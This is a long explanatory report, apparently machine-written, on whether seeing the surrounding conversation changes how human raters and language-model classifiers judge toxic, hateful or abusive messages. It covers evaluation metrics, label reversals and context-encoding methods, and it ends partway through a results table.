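# Does Context Help Language Models Detect Harmful Speech?

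## What context means and how its effect is measured

Harmful-speech detection is the task of deciding whether a message is toxic, hateful or abusive. Human moderators do this work on social platforms, and large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, increasingly do it too. The right verdict can depend on the surrounding conversation as well as the words of the message. "Keep the hell out" sounds hostile on its own, but as a reply to "What was the title of that 'hell out' movie?" it merely answers a question. This is the opening example in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021). Context can also make a mild message seem hostile. *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "Nope, I don't think so" as a reply to "might it be that I am sincere?"

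Anyone who sees only the replies will probably misjudge both, flagging the harmless one in the film example and missing the harmful one in the other. Whether seeing the conversation improves a model's verdicts has to be tested, and the answer depends partly on what counts as an improvement. The two examples alone therefore don't show that a model should always see the conversation.

Platforms now face this question in practice. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports that Google's Perspective API, long the usual tool for automatically scoring toxic comments, stopped admitting new users in February 2026 and closes at the end of the year. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) treats the closure as part of a broader shift to moderation by generative language models. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced in March 2026 that it would use advanced AI models for moderation. In *Meta's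 Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked for regular audits of how such models perform. On 1 October 2026, the Board called for public comments in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*. There it lists sarcasm, humor and coded language among the known weaknesses of language models, and asks how to enable contextual analysis "while preventing bias and hallucinated outputs".

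In a response the same month, CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, said that harmful content can look benign to a system without enough context. One of its examples is an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with the caption "- 6 million" and a juice box emoji. The emoji stands for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews", but the caption alone shows only a number and a drink. CyberWell wants context to help a system catch hatred that moderation misses, while someone who has lost a post to a misread joke wants context to make the same system flag less.

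### Harmful speech and the kinds of context

The words "toxic", "hateful" and "abusive" overlap, and researchers disagree on how. Pavlopoulos and colleagues call a comment toxic if it is so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that people are likely to leave the discussion, and Perspective's definition is nearly the same. Hate speech must target people for their identity. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* defines it as communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, gender or another identity factor. According to the same page, international law has no universal definition of hate speech.

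Abusive language is harder to define. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) applies the term to any hurtful language that harms, insults, demeans or intimidates people. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) says the term strongly implies intention and treats hate speech as one type of abusive language. It distinguishes personal attacks from hate speech because a personal attack need not be motivated by the victim's identity. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) treats abusive language as one part of toxicity, alongside hate speech and sexual harassment.

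These differences affect scores. An insult to one user's intelligence may be toxic and abusive without being hateful, so a model instructed to detect hate speech will lose points for correctly leaving it unflagged if the labels mark toxicity. The differences also affect how much context a judge needs, since a definition may depend on the speaker's intention, which is often unclear from the words alone. Where the distinctions do not matter, this report uses "harmful" to cover all of these terms.

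Xenos and colleagues define context as any information that helps a reader understand what a post means and what its author intended. For the experiments on language models, it is useful to separate context into the conversation, the topic and the speaker.

Conversational context is the other messages in the same exchange as the target, the message the model has to classify. The smallest useful amount is the parent, the message the target replies to, and much of the research uses only that. *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (2026) instead gives the model the preceding ten seconds of chat from a live-streaming site. *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication* (2026) supplies the 20 messages before the target and the 20 after it. Later messages can show how the participants took a remark, but they are not available to a filter that acts when the remark is posted.

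Background information comes from outside the exchange, such as the subject of the video people are commenting on or the meaning of the juice box. Speaker background is information about the author, such as membership of a group that the message mentions. It matters a great deal for reclaimed slurs, which members of the insulted group (the in-group) use among themselves without contempt. The same word from someone outside the group (the out-group) may be abuse. *Policy Over Purpose* tests moderation systems on these slurs, using in-group members' judgements of whether each use is reclaimed or derogatory.

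Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021), in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, also mention images and the network of who interacts with whom as types of context. They leave user metadata out of their experiments because platforms differ in what they make available, which also limits the use of speaker background in practice.

### A bare prompt and a prompt with context

Context reaches a language model as additional text in its prompt. Yue and Vance, who audited seven language models on news comments, used a pair of prompts that differ very little. In shortened form, and with the film example filled in, the pair looks like this:

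| Part of the prompt | Bare | With the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "Rate the toxicity of the comment below." | The comment replies to an earlier one, which comes first as context. "Rate the toxicity of the reply only." |
| Options | Very toxic; toxic; hard to say; not toxic | The same |
| Text | Comment: "Keep the hell out" | Earlier comment: "What was the title of that 'hell out' movie?" Reply to rate: "Keep the hell out" |
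| Answer | One letter | The same |

The instruction is to rate only the reply because a model that scores the parent and reply together will flag the wrong person when the parent is an insult and the reply is calm. Both prompts are zero-shot, meaning they contain no solved examples, unlike few-shot prompts.

Studies differ in how much information their prompts without context include. Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic (2025), in *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages*, compare two prompts for comments in Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian. The one without context already mentions that the comment responds to a YouTube or TikTok video, and asks the model to consider regional slang, sarcasm and culture. The other adds a short handwritten description of the video. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), the model receives only a post's title and body, with an instruction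 to infer nothing from images, links, comments, the name of the forum or missing context. The same added paragraph of context could easily improve detection more over one of these baselines than over the other.

### What the scores measure

Researchers score either prompt by comparing the model's verdict on each message with a gold label, which is a human judgement, often decided by majority vote. In the news comments that Yue and Vance use, a comment counts as toxic when at least half of its crowd raters call it toxic or very toxic. Raters don't always agree. A single rater from that corpus, checked against the majority of the comment's other raters, finds only about 60% of the toxic comments.

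Five measures recur in this literature. The flag rate is the share of all messages that the model flags as harmful. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful under the gold labels, and recall is the share of harmful messages that the model flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the model flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R), which is low whenever either is low.

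In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 messages are harmful. A model that reads each message alone flags 70 of the harmful ones and 90 of the harmless ones. When it reads the same messages with context, it flags 60 of the harmful ones and 30 of the harmless ones.

| | Message alone | With context |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages flagged (of 100) | 70 | 60 |
| Harmless messages flagged (of 900) | 90 | 30 |
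| Flag rate | 16% | 9% |
| Precision | 70/160 = 0.44 | 60/90 = 0.67 |
| Recall | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| False-positive rate | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| F1 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

Adding context raises F1 from 0.54 to 0.63 and removes 60 false alarms, but the model also misses ten more harmful messages. A paper that reports only F1 will leave out those extra misses. Context makes the results worse overall for anyone who considers missing a harmful message more than six times as bad as wrongly flagging a harmless one. F1 doesn't account for how a particular platform or its users weigh these errors.

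In this example, context produced leniency, a lower tendency to flag the same message. This corrected some errors and caused others. Context also helped the model tell harmful messages from harmless ones. The model dropped 70 of its 160 flags but kept 60 harmful messages flagged. Had it dropped 70 flags at random, about 39 harmful messages would have remained flagged and precision would have stayed at 0.44. One way to separate leniency from better discrimination in real data is to fix the flag rate. In addition to using the models' ordinary verdicts, Yue and Vance rank comments by the model's score and flag only as many as have a gold label of toxic.

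The effect of context also depends on whether the model already flags too much or too little. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier findings that GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-Chat tended to over-predict abuse, while Flan-T5 and OPT-IML tended to under-predict it. These models are old, but the point still applies. Context that makes a model more lenient can correct many errors if the model flags too much, but would mostly introduce new ones if it already flags too little.

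Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor measure when harmful messages are rare. In the example, the model scores 88% on messages alone, while a program that flagged nothing would score 90%. Precision and F1 shift with the share of harmful messages in the test set. About 51% of the comments in the Balkan dataset are toxic, against 7.6% of the news comments in Yue and Vance's audit. A model with a recall of 0.70 and a false-positive rate of 0.10 would have a precision of roughly 0.88 on the Balkan comments and 0.37 on the news comments, though its ability is the same. Comparing a model's results with and without context on the same messages is therefore safer than comparing F1 scores across papers.

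Even then, the totals show only the net change. If a model flags ten fewer harmful messages, that could mean it changed ten verdicts, or that it removed 25 flags and added 15. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the verdicts on each message.

### Four ways to set up the comparison

So far the gold labels have stayed fixed. But the people who make them also either see the context or do not, which gives four possible designs:

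| | Raters saw the message alone | Raters saw the context |
|---|---|---|
| **Model sees the message alone** | Model and raters judge the same bare text | The model has to match judgements based on information it lacks |
| **Model sees the context** | A correct use of context can count as an error | Model and raters both judge the message in its setting |

A comparison within one column isolates the effect of the model's input, because the labels do not change. The two columns can still give different results. Suppose that raters who saw "Keep the hell out" alone labelled it toxic. A model that reads the parent and correctly calls the reply harmless then loses a point, so its score may fall even though it understands the reply better. The same answer gains a point when scored against labels from raters who saw the parent. These labels seem better for testing whether context helps, provided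 that one trusts the raters who had more information. Pavlopoulos and colleagues made that assumption explicitly and tested all their classifiers on labels from raters who had seen the context.

Conversely, a comparison within one row keeps the model's verdicts fixed and changes only the key, which can change the score by itself. For example, new raters who see the parent messages might decide that 20 of the 100 messages labeled harmful are harmless. If the model that flagged 160 messages without context had flagged 15 of those 20, it now has 55 correct flags and 105 false alarms, and its F1 falls from 0.54 to 0.46.

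A comparison is unreliable if it scores a model without context against labels made without context, and a model with context against labels made with context. This changes both the model's input and the gold labels, so the two final scores alone can't show how much each change contributed to the difference. The flag rate avoids this problem because it doesn't need gold labels. It can show whether a model has become more lenient or more severe, but not whether that change was correct.

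Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic vary only what the model sees. They labelled the comments themselves, knowing the videos, and ran every model with and without the video description. Yue and Vance do the same for most of their data, using labels from raters who never saw the parent comment. For 9,903 of the replies, they can also use new labels from raters who did see it, which Xenos and colleagues collected for 10,000 comments from the same news corpus. Those replies can therefore be used to test all four combinations of labels made with or without context and models run with or without it.

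Labels made "with context" may not reflect the context. Pavlopoulos and colleagues noticed in early trials that crowd workers who were shown more of the preceding comments tended to ignore them. They therefore showed only the parent comment and the discussion title, and made workers compare the two comments by asking whether the parent was less, more or equally toxic. Raters do change some labels after seeing context, but labels can also change for other reasons. Anuchitanukul and colleagues reviewed 1,070 tweets whose majority label differed with and without context, and judged that the context had been needed in 55% of them. Most of the others had been mislabeled in one of the two rounds, and the rest were so unclear that either label was arbitrary.

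## How context changes the judgements of human raters

Showing a model the conversation around a message can correct the model's judgement only if the conversation changes what the right judgement is. To find out how often this happens, researchers ask people to rate messages with and without that context.

### How often verdicts change

Pavlopoulos and colleagues drew 250 comments at random from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. One group of crowd workers rated each comment alone. A separate group also saw the parent comment and the title of the discussion. Three workers per group rated each comment, and the researchers averaged the three scores and rounded the result to toxic or not toxic. By these labels, 11 comments were toxic alone and 16 were toxic in context. The two groups' labels differed on 13 comments (5.2%), of which nine were toxic only in context and four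 were toxic only when rated alone.

One of the four, "Flaming gays? Or Burn a gay?", replies to a concern that people might misread a flame drawn on top of a gay pride emblem, so it is a question about a picture. Context can also make a comment look worse. "Pigs Are People Too" seems harmless until the reader learns that it answers a question about a lesbian user.

The researchers report the rise in toxicity as statistically significant, but 13 reversals are weak evidence of its direction. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as nine to four would occur about 27% of the time. Their larger dataset is better evidence for a rise. In one half, workers who saw only the comment called 59 of 10,000 comments toxic, while in the other half, workers who also saw the parent comment and title called 151 of 10,000 toxic. Because the two halves contain different comments,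 this dataset can't show how many judgements context reversed.

Xenos and colleagues had five new raters judge each of their 10,000 news comments in context, and compared the results with the original labels. A comment's score is the share of its raters who call it toxic. This score fell in context for 24.3% of the comments, rose for 9.6% and stayed the same for the rest. Most of the shifts were too small to cross the line between toxic and not toxic, and 94.7% of the comments kept the same yes-or-no label. About 5% of labels reversed, then, as on Wikipedia, but here context mostly made raters more lenient. (Xenos and colleagues describe the earlier Wikipedia result as a fall in toxicity too. It was a rise.)

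The effect was much larger on Twitter. In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021) had three crowd workers label each of 8,018 tweets, first with the preceding thread and about three months later without it. The workers labelled 800 tweets (10%) abusive when they saw the thread and 1,472 (18%) when they didn't.

The choice of tweets probably enlarged this drop. Menini and colleagues started from an existing dataset and could use only tweets that were still online, since users had deleted some and Twitter had suspended some accounts. They recovered 38% of the tweets originally labelled abusive and 55% of the others. If the worst abuse was the most likely to disappear, the remaining "abusive" tweets would include an unusual amount of swearing among friends, which raters may no longer judge abusive once they read the thread.

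Collecting comments by searching for hateful words also produces more reversals than random sampling. For *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022) collected 6,846 Reddit comments that either contained a hate word or replied to a comment containing one. Raters labelled each as hate, counter speech (a challenge to someone else's hate) or neutral. They write that seeing the parent comment changed the judgement of most comments, but their percentages imply about 38%. About 12% of the comments were judged hateful only with the parent and 9% only without it, so about 21% switched between hateful and not hateful.

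So a single figure for how often context matters would be misleading. Context seems to change the judgement of about one in twenty randomly chosen comments, but the rate can be several times higher for messages selected for their vocabulary. Whether context makes more comments seem toxic or harmless also depends on how many seem toxic alone. Few Wikipedia comments do, so context has more opportunities to make a comment seem toxic than to make one seem harmless. Even so, raters judged 4 of the 11 comments that seemed toxic alone to be harmless in context, and only 9 of the other 239 to be toxic.

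Almost any remark might be judged either toxic or benign if the context can be invented freely. In *Toximatics*, Das and Balke (2024) studied toxicity in spoken situations, using machine-written material rather than recorded speech. They had a language model invent situations intended to make a given sentence toxic or benign, and in some cases new sentences as well. One of their examples, "You're so lucky to be able to work from home", can offend without mentioning any identity group. Ten crowd workers rated each of 19,800 pairs of remark and situation on a five-point scale, with moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The workers did not also rate the remarks alone, so the study does not show how often context reversed a judgement. Because the situations were invented, it also cannot show how often such cases occur in real conversation.

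Xenos and colleagues trained several models to predict how far a comment's score would move once raters saw the parent comment. The best was based on BERT, an early language model that researchers adapt to a task by further training. To test it, they collected new ratings in context for the 250 comments it ranked as most sensitive to context in a corpus of two million, and for 250 random ones. They counted a comment as sensitive if its score moved by more than the combined standard errors of the two groups of raters. Of the selected comments, 39.6% were sensitive, compared with 17.2% of the random ones.

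The predictor used only the target message. Adding the parent message did not improve its predictions in preliminary trials, perhaps because a reply such as "NO!!" already shows that context is missing. A moderation system could use such a predictor to fetch the conversation only when it is likely to matter, although about six in ten of these fetches would be unnecessary.

### What reversals do to a model's score

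The 250 Wikipedia comments are a small sample, but we can use them to work out what happens when a model that sees context is evaluated against labels from raters who did not.

| | Toxic in context | Harmless in context | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Toxic alone** | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| **Harmless alone** | 9 | 230 | 239 |
| **Total** | 16 | 234 | 250 |

A model that read context perfectly would reproduce every label given with context (the columns). Graded on the labels given without context (the rows), it would get 237 of 250 right, an accuracy of 94.8%. In general, if a share *r* of labels reverses in context, such a model scores 1 − *r*. It can score higher only by ignoring context in some cases where context matters. A program that flags nothing would score 95.6% on the same labels, more than the model that reads context perfectly.

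F1 falls much further. The perfect model flags 16 comments, including 7 of the 11 that the context-free labels mark as toxic. Its precision is therefore 7/16 and its recall 7/11, which gives an F1 of 0.52. If *b* messages are harmful both with and without context, and *d* messages have their labels reversed, F1 is 2*b*/(2*b* + *d*). Reversals can therefore lower F1 substantially even when they are a tiny share of all messages, because they can still be numerous relative to the harmful ones.

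A model that sees no context and perfectly imitates the first group of raters also scores the same 94.8% accuracy and 0.52 F1 against the labels made in context. If those labels are right, reading the parent comment could raise the model's accuracy by at most 5.2 points, but its F1 by as much as 0.48. Whether context seems to matter on Wikipedia therefore depends heavily on the measure.

Menini and colleagues report only the total number of tweets labelled abusive in each condition, which fell from 1,472 without context to 800 with it. At least 672 labels must therefore have changed. A classifier that matched every label given with context would score at most 91.6% accuracy and an F1 of 0.70 against the context-free labels.

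Pavlopoulos and colleagues also used their larger dataset to test whether context helped classifiers. They tried a small neural network, BERT, a version of BERT trained on 100,000 news comments, and Google's Perspective. Each classifier received the comment either alone or with its parent comment, and they scored the results against the labels that raters had given in context. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

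BERT trained on labels made without context had an AUC of 75.9% with the comment alone and 74.6% or 73.3% with the parent comment, depending on how the parent was added. Attaching the parent's text to the comment raised Perspective's AUC from 79.3% to 81.9% and that of the BERT trained on news comments from 78.1% to 81.7%, but neither increase was statistically significant. Training on labels made in context did not lead to consistent gains either.

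Pavlopoulos and colleagues' result is weak evidence that context is useless to a classifier. Each test split held about 2,000 comments, of which only about 30 were toxic, so a gain of three points could easily go undetected. They suspect that comments which depend on context were too rare for the classifiers to learn from, or to affect the test scores. Xenos and colleagues later found some support for this: adding the parent comment visibly reduced Perspective's error on comments whose human score had changed by at least 0.2 when raters saw the parent, but made no visible difference over the whole set.

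### Noise and different raters

Some of the reversals counted so far as effects of context must be ordinary disagreement between raters. Suppose each rater has a 30% chance of calling a borderline comment toxic, with or without context. The majority of three raters will then call it toxic about 22% of the time, and two separate panels of three will give it opposite labels about 34% of the time. A proper comparison would have a second panel rate the same messages under the same condition, to measure how many labels reverse when the context stays the same.

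The tweets give a rough measure of how often labels change without context. An earlier project had labelled 1,931 of them abusive, and the workers Menini and colleagues hired labelled 1,472 abusive. Neither group saw the thread, so at least 459 labels, or 5.7%, changed without context. The earlier project defined its categories differently, so not all of this change is noise, but it is as large as the whole effect on Wikipedia or in the news comments. Anuchitanukul and colleagues found that context explained 55% of the reversals for tweets. If the same share held on Wikipedia, context would account for reversals in about 3% of comments.

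The studies also differ in how well they matched their groups of raters. For the 250 Wikipedia comments, Pavlopoulos and colleagues had only 19 workers who saw context and 23 who did not, so one unusually strict worker could affect dozens of comments. Xenos and colleagues compared new, high-accuracy raters from seven English-speaking countries with whoever had originally labelled the corpus.

The number of raters per comment also differed. Xenos and colleagues say the original labels came from ten raters per comment, but Yue and Vance count four for most of the corpus. One toxic vote gives a score of 25% with four raters and 20% with five, so the score falls even though the number of toxic votes is the same. Yue and Vance's rule also counts a tie as toxic, so two votes are enough on a panel of four, while a panel of five needs three. These effects of panel size could explain some of the apparent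 leniency in the news comments.

Menini and colleagues drew on the same pool of workers for both rounds, which makes the drop they found harder to attribute to differences between raters. Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak (2022), in *Quantifying the impact of context on the quality of manual hate speech*, controlled for this more tightly by having the same trained annotators label more than 10,000 YouTube comments in and out of context. They report that context improved the quality of the labels.

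The choice of raters can matter more than the context. *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* (Madhyastha, Founta and Specia, 2023) compared raters by gender, politics and age, using a separate batch of 500 moderator-removed Reddit comments for each comparison. Three raters from each group judged each comment without context, and three others from the same group judged it with the title and image of the post it answered. The table gives the share of comments that a majority of each group called toxic.

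| Raters | Comment alone | With title and image |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 50.6% | 55.7% |
| Men | 47.4% | 51.4% |
| Left-leaning | 27.4% | 34.8% |
| Centre | 23.4% | 31.0% |
| Right-leaning | 10.2% | 4.8% |
| Under 30 | 22.2% | 31.0% |
| 30 and over | 29.6% | 34.2% |

Left-leaning and right-leaning raters differed by 17 points on the same comments before seeing any context, twice the drop that Menini and colleagues found. If the raters who see context have a somewhat different political mix from those who don't, that difference could therefore produce an apparent effect of context in either direction. Context widened the gap, making left-leaning raters more severe and right-leaning raters more lenient. *ModelCitizens* (2025), which used invented conversations, found that raters also differ by whether they belong to the targeted group.

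Across all groups, the share of toxic judgements rose from 33.5% when raters saw only the comment to 37.9% when they also saw the title and image. Madhyastha and colleagues conclude that context leads people to see more toxicity and call the difference significant, although the p-value they print is above 0.05. However, raters who saw the title and image judged them together with the comment. They marked the comment itself as toxic in only 81.2% of the toxic cases, which is about 31% of all judgements and slightly less than the 33.5% for comments alone. The rise seems to come from offensive titles and images rather than from comments that looked worse in context.

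Raters agreed with each other less when they also saw the title and image. Kappa fell from 0.36 to 0.20 in the gender batch, and it fell in the other two batches too. This may be partly because raters had more material to disagree about.

### Whether leniency is a correction

When raters forgive a message after seeing its context, they may have understood it better, sided with a speaker who was provoked, or become used to the tone of a hostile thread. These explanations predict different patterns.

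The first explanation best fits the tweets that contain swearing. In one thread, a user jokes about making an angry phone call, and another plays the person who answers, "I'm fucking hanging up now." Without the thread, this reply looks aggressive. Menini and colleagues found that the correlation between swear words and abusive labels was 0.77 when workers saw only the tweet and 0.39 when they also saw the thread. Having fewer abusive labels was bound to lower the correlation somewhat, but removing the same number at random would have lowered it only to about 0.54. The workers must therefore have dropped labels disproportionately often from tweets with swear words. Without the thread, they had apparently treated swearing as a sign of abuse.

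Provocation is harder to judge because the right label depends on what the raters are supposed to detect. In an example from Yu and colleagues, someone calls women stupid and hate-filled, and another user replies that this person might be an "a\*\*hole". Raters called the reply hate when they saw it alone and counter speech when they also saw the comment it answered. The change is a correction if hate requires an intention to vilify or incite hatred. But if the raters are looking for toxicity, the reply is just as rude in context, and excusing it looks more like sympathy than a correction.

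In a similar case from the news comments, a user complains that people who ruined the environment in their own country "are now coming here", and the reply ends "Or are you just revealing your innate bigotry and racism?" Of the raters who saw only the reply, 70% called it toxic. None of those who also saw the complaint did, although they were rating toxicity and the reply still makes a personal accusation.

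Raters who saw the parent comment do not seem to have excused provoked speakers on the whole, though they may have excused some. If such sympathy were common, seeing the parent should have made raters most lenient towards replies to toxic comments. But Yue and Vance's analysis of the same news comments found that, under labels from raters who saw each comment alone, a reply to a toxic comment was 2.48 times as likely to be toxic as a reply to a harmless one. Under labels from raters who saw the parent, it was 3.36 times as likely. The increase could even be due to raters judging a reply more harshly when its parent was hostile.

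Habituation should grow with exposure. Menini and colleagues note that workers called fewer tweets abusive the longer the thread they had read. But tweets from long threads also looked less abusive to workers who saw no thread at all:

| Earlier tweets in the thread | Abusive, tweet alone | Abusive, with the thread | Share of abusive labels lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 11.6% | 42% |
| 2 to 5 | 18.1% | 9.7% | 47% |
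| 6 or more | 14.1% | 6.2% | 56% |

The drop is about eight points in every row, so most of the pattern Menini and colleagues describe was already there before raters read the threads. The drop does grow with thread length as a share of the abusive labels. This could be because raters get used to hostility or, more simply, because a longer thread tells them more about what a tweet means. Length is also a poor measure of hostility, since a long thread may be friendly throughout. To separate the two explanations, a study would need to show raters the same message after a hostile thread and after a calm one that reveals just as much about its meaning.

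## Classifiers trained to read the conversation

A classifier has to learn from examples how context changes the correct label. Researchers take a small language model such as BERT, give it thousands of messages with their gold labels, and adjust its internal weights until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. This was the standard way to build a detector before large models could do the task from a prompt, and the studies from before 2025 are now mostly of historical interest. Small classifiers still need little computation, though. *Graphically Speaking* (Nouri, Cointet and Clavel, 2025) estimates that its classifier takes about 0.85 seconds per message, compared with 6 to 12 seconds on an ordinary processor for two older generative models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-13B.

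The reported effects of context range from large gains to none. In a 2024 study of messaging groups, adding the preceding messages raised AUC from 0.784 to 0.926. Yu and colleagues found in 2022 that including the parent comment improved the detection of hate and counter speech on Reddit. In *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (2023), Pérez and colleagues studied Spanish-language replies to news outlets on Twitter. Context raised F1 by about 0.02 when the classifier only had to separate hateful replies from the rest, and by about 0.06 on a version of the task with finer categories.

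Other researchers found that context helped little or not at all, as in the 2020 experiments on Wikipedia comments. In *Humans Need Context, What about Machines?*, Bourgeade and colleagues (2024) tested the post title, the preceding comment, and both as context. According to Nouri and colleagues, even small changes in this choice affected performance. In *HICC*, Schmid, von Däniken and colleagues write that the research "has not yielded a decisive answer" and name Pérez and colleagues' result as the one clear exception. The studies differ in too many ways for a count of gains and null results to be informative, but these differences explain much of the disagreement.

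### Three ways to encode the conversation

In one Reddit thread, a user writes only "No u". Annotators labelled the comment abusive because it belongs to an exchange that began with a homophobic insult three replies earlier. A classifier needs a way to use that insult as context while still classifying only the comment.

The simplest way to give a classifier the conversation is to join the messages into one text, with a special marker between them. BERT turns this text into a vector, a list of 768 numbers that summarises it, and a final layer turns the vector into the probability that the target message is harmful. Joining the messages lets the model relate any word of a reply to any word of the message it answers. But only the marker and the order show which message is the target, and BERT accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a long thread may not fit.

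A second method encodes the target and the context as separate vectors and passes both to the final layer. Anuchitanukul and colleagues tried three ways to produce the context vector: encoding all the earlier messages as one text, summing the vectors of the individual messages, and passing those vectors in order through a recurrent network, which updates a running summary after each one. Separate encoding keeps the target distinct, but the model can no longer match individual words in the target with words in the context.

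The third method arranges the conversation as a graph, in which each comment is a point and each reply a link. Nouri and colleagues start with a BERT vector for every comment and then update each vector from those of its neighbours:

xₘ(new) = f(Σₙ αₘₙ W xₙ)

Here xₙ is the vector of a neighbouring comment, W is a matrix that the model learns, and f is a fixed non-linear function. The weights αₘₙ, which sum to 1, determine how much each neighbour counts, and the model computes them from the two comments' vectors. One such update (a layer) brings in information from comments one link away, and three layers bring it in from three links away. The final layer then receives both the target's updated vector and its original one. Models with one or two layers missed the abuse in "No u", and models with three or more caught it.

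Nouri and colleagues compared all three methods on the Contextual Abuse Dataset, about 25,000 comments from 16 Reddit forums known for abuse. It suits the purpose well. Two trained annotators labelled each comment after reading the whole preceding thread, settled their disagreements under expert supervision, and recorded whether they had needed the context. They had for about a third of the abusive comments. The scores are averages over ten training runs:

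| What the classifier receives | F1 |
|---|---|
| Target alone | 0.745 |
| Conversation joined into one text | 0.742 |
| Messages encoded separately | 0.749 |
| Graph of replies | 0.762 |

The graph added 1.7 points, and the other two methods made almost no difference. The test of joined text does not fully isolate the effect of context, because Nouri and colleagues also switched from BERT to Longformer, a model that accepts longer inputs.

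Anuchitanukul and colleagues found a similar pattern on eight test sets. Joining the context and target into one text lowered F1 on seven of them, by as much as 13 points on one set of Reddit threads. They attribute this to the length limit, which often cut the joined text short. The best of their three methods for encoding the context and target separately beat using the target alone on all eight sets, but by less than 3 points on seven. Even those gains are somewhat overstated, because each method was best on some sets, and someone building a real system couldn't use the test results to choose between them.

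### Whether the labels depend on context

A classifier cannot learn to use context if its training labels do not depend on context. In *Context Matters*, Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues (2025) trained four classifiers on 153,144 Twitter replies and concluded that context substantially improves detection. But their labels came from Google's Perspective, which normally scores a text by itself. If it scored the replies that way, the parent tweet did not affect any label and could only add noise.

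Their results fit this reading. Adding the parent's text left BERT's F1 at 0.70 and lowered the scores of the other three models, in one case from 0.84 to 0.73. The improvements came from extra features such as sentiment scores and word counts, which raised BERT's F1 to 0.82. Many of these features describe the reply itself, and the baseline without context lacked them. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of context from the effect of describing the reply more fully.

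Alharthi and colleagues also tested facts about the account that the reply addresses, such as its number of followers. Using these features alone gave F1 scores between 0.17 and 0.34, compared with 0.28 for flagging every reply. Adding them to the other features helped little or not at all. Because these features describe the person being answered, the result doesn't show whether information about the person replying would help.

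The labels are probably also a problem in *Putting Context in Context* (Penzo, Longa and colleagues, 2024). Penzo and colleagues trained a classifier on 5,651 of the tweets that Menini and colleagues had labelled twice, with and without the thread. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for abusive and other tweets, was 0.807 with the tweet alone and 0.814 with the thread, not a significant difference. Penzo and colleagues describe the labels as made in context, but about 18% of their tweets are labelled abusive. Menini and colleagues' workers flagged that share without the thread, and only 10% with it. If Penzo and colleagues used the labels made without context, a classifier that understood the thread would have been marked wrong whenever the thread changed whether a tweet was abusive.

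In Yu and colleagues' Reddit data, by contrast, labels switched far more often, so a classifier had more to gain from seeing the parent comment. A similar effect may explain the larger gain Pérez and colleagues found on their finer task, since a news story can show whom a vague insult is aimed at, even when the comment is clearly an insult without it.

Where context rarely reverses a tweet's label, researchers can try to create examples in which it does. Anuchitanukul and colleagues used GPT-2, an early generative model, to write toxic context for harmless tweets, then labelled those tweets toxic. Adding these examples to the real ones raised F1 from 0.413 to 0.425 on Menini and colleagues' tweets, and from 0.220 to 0.264 on the tweets whose labels had changed in context. Training only on a wider mix of synthetic examples raised F1 on the changed-label tweets to 0.449 but lowered the overall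 F1 to 0.237. That mix included thousands of profane tweets labelled harmless and some clean ones labelled toxic, so a classifier could do well on the changed-label tweets by learning that swearing is harmless, without reading any context.

### How many examples a classifier needs

Even with suitable labels, a classifier has to learn how to use the extra text. Penzo and colleagues measured how much data this takes on a different task, deciding whether a claim on the debate site Kialo supports or opposes the claim it answers. With all 122,681 training examples, macro-F1 was 0.728 with the claim alone and 0.812 with the parent claim added. Adding the rest of the thread lowered it slightly to 0.805. It rose to 0.837 only when each claim was also tagged with its author, such as "1st user", so the model could tell who was answering whom.

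With 6,354 examples, every model that read the whole thread did worse than the one that read only the claim. The whole-thread models needed between 24,000 and 49,000 examples to match the model that read the claim and its parent. Most datasets of abusive conversations are smaller than that. Anuchitanukul and colleagues, for example, had 13,584 training comments from the Contextual Abuse Dataset and 6,316 tweets.

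Dataset size cannot be the whole explanation, however. Anuchitanukul and colleagues also trained on 69,274 messages from conversations between people and chatbots, and their best encoding gained only 1.7 points. Classifiers also need much less data to learn from a single parent than from a thread. With the same 6,354 Kialo examples, adding the parent already raised macro-F1 from 0.702 to 0.761.

That last figure helps in reading a null result from November 2026. Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026), in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, collected 7,388 pairs of a parent and a reply, in English and Danish, and trained four multilingual models on about four fifths of them. The best model had an average F1 of 0.816 with the reply alone and 0.820 with the parent joined to it. That average covers three tasks: detecting hate, detecting constructive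 speech, and deciding whether the reply agrees with its parent. The results for hateful replies and for agreement look like this:

| Model | Hateful replies, reply alone | Hateful replies, with parent | Agreement, reply alone | Agreement, with parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| multilingual-e5-large | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
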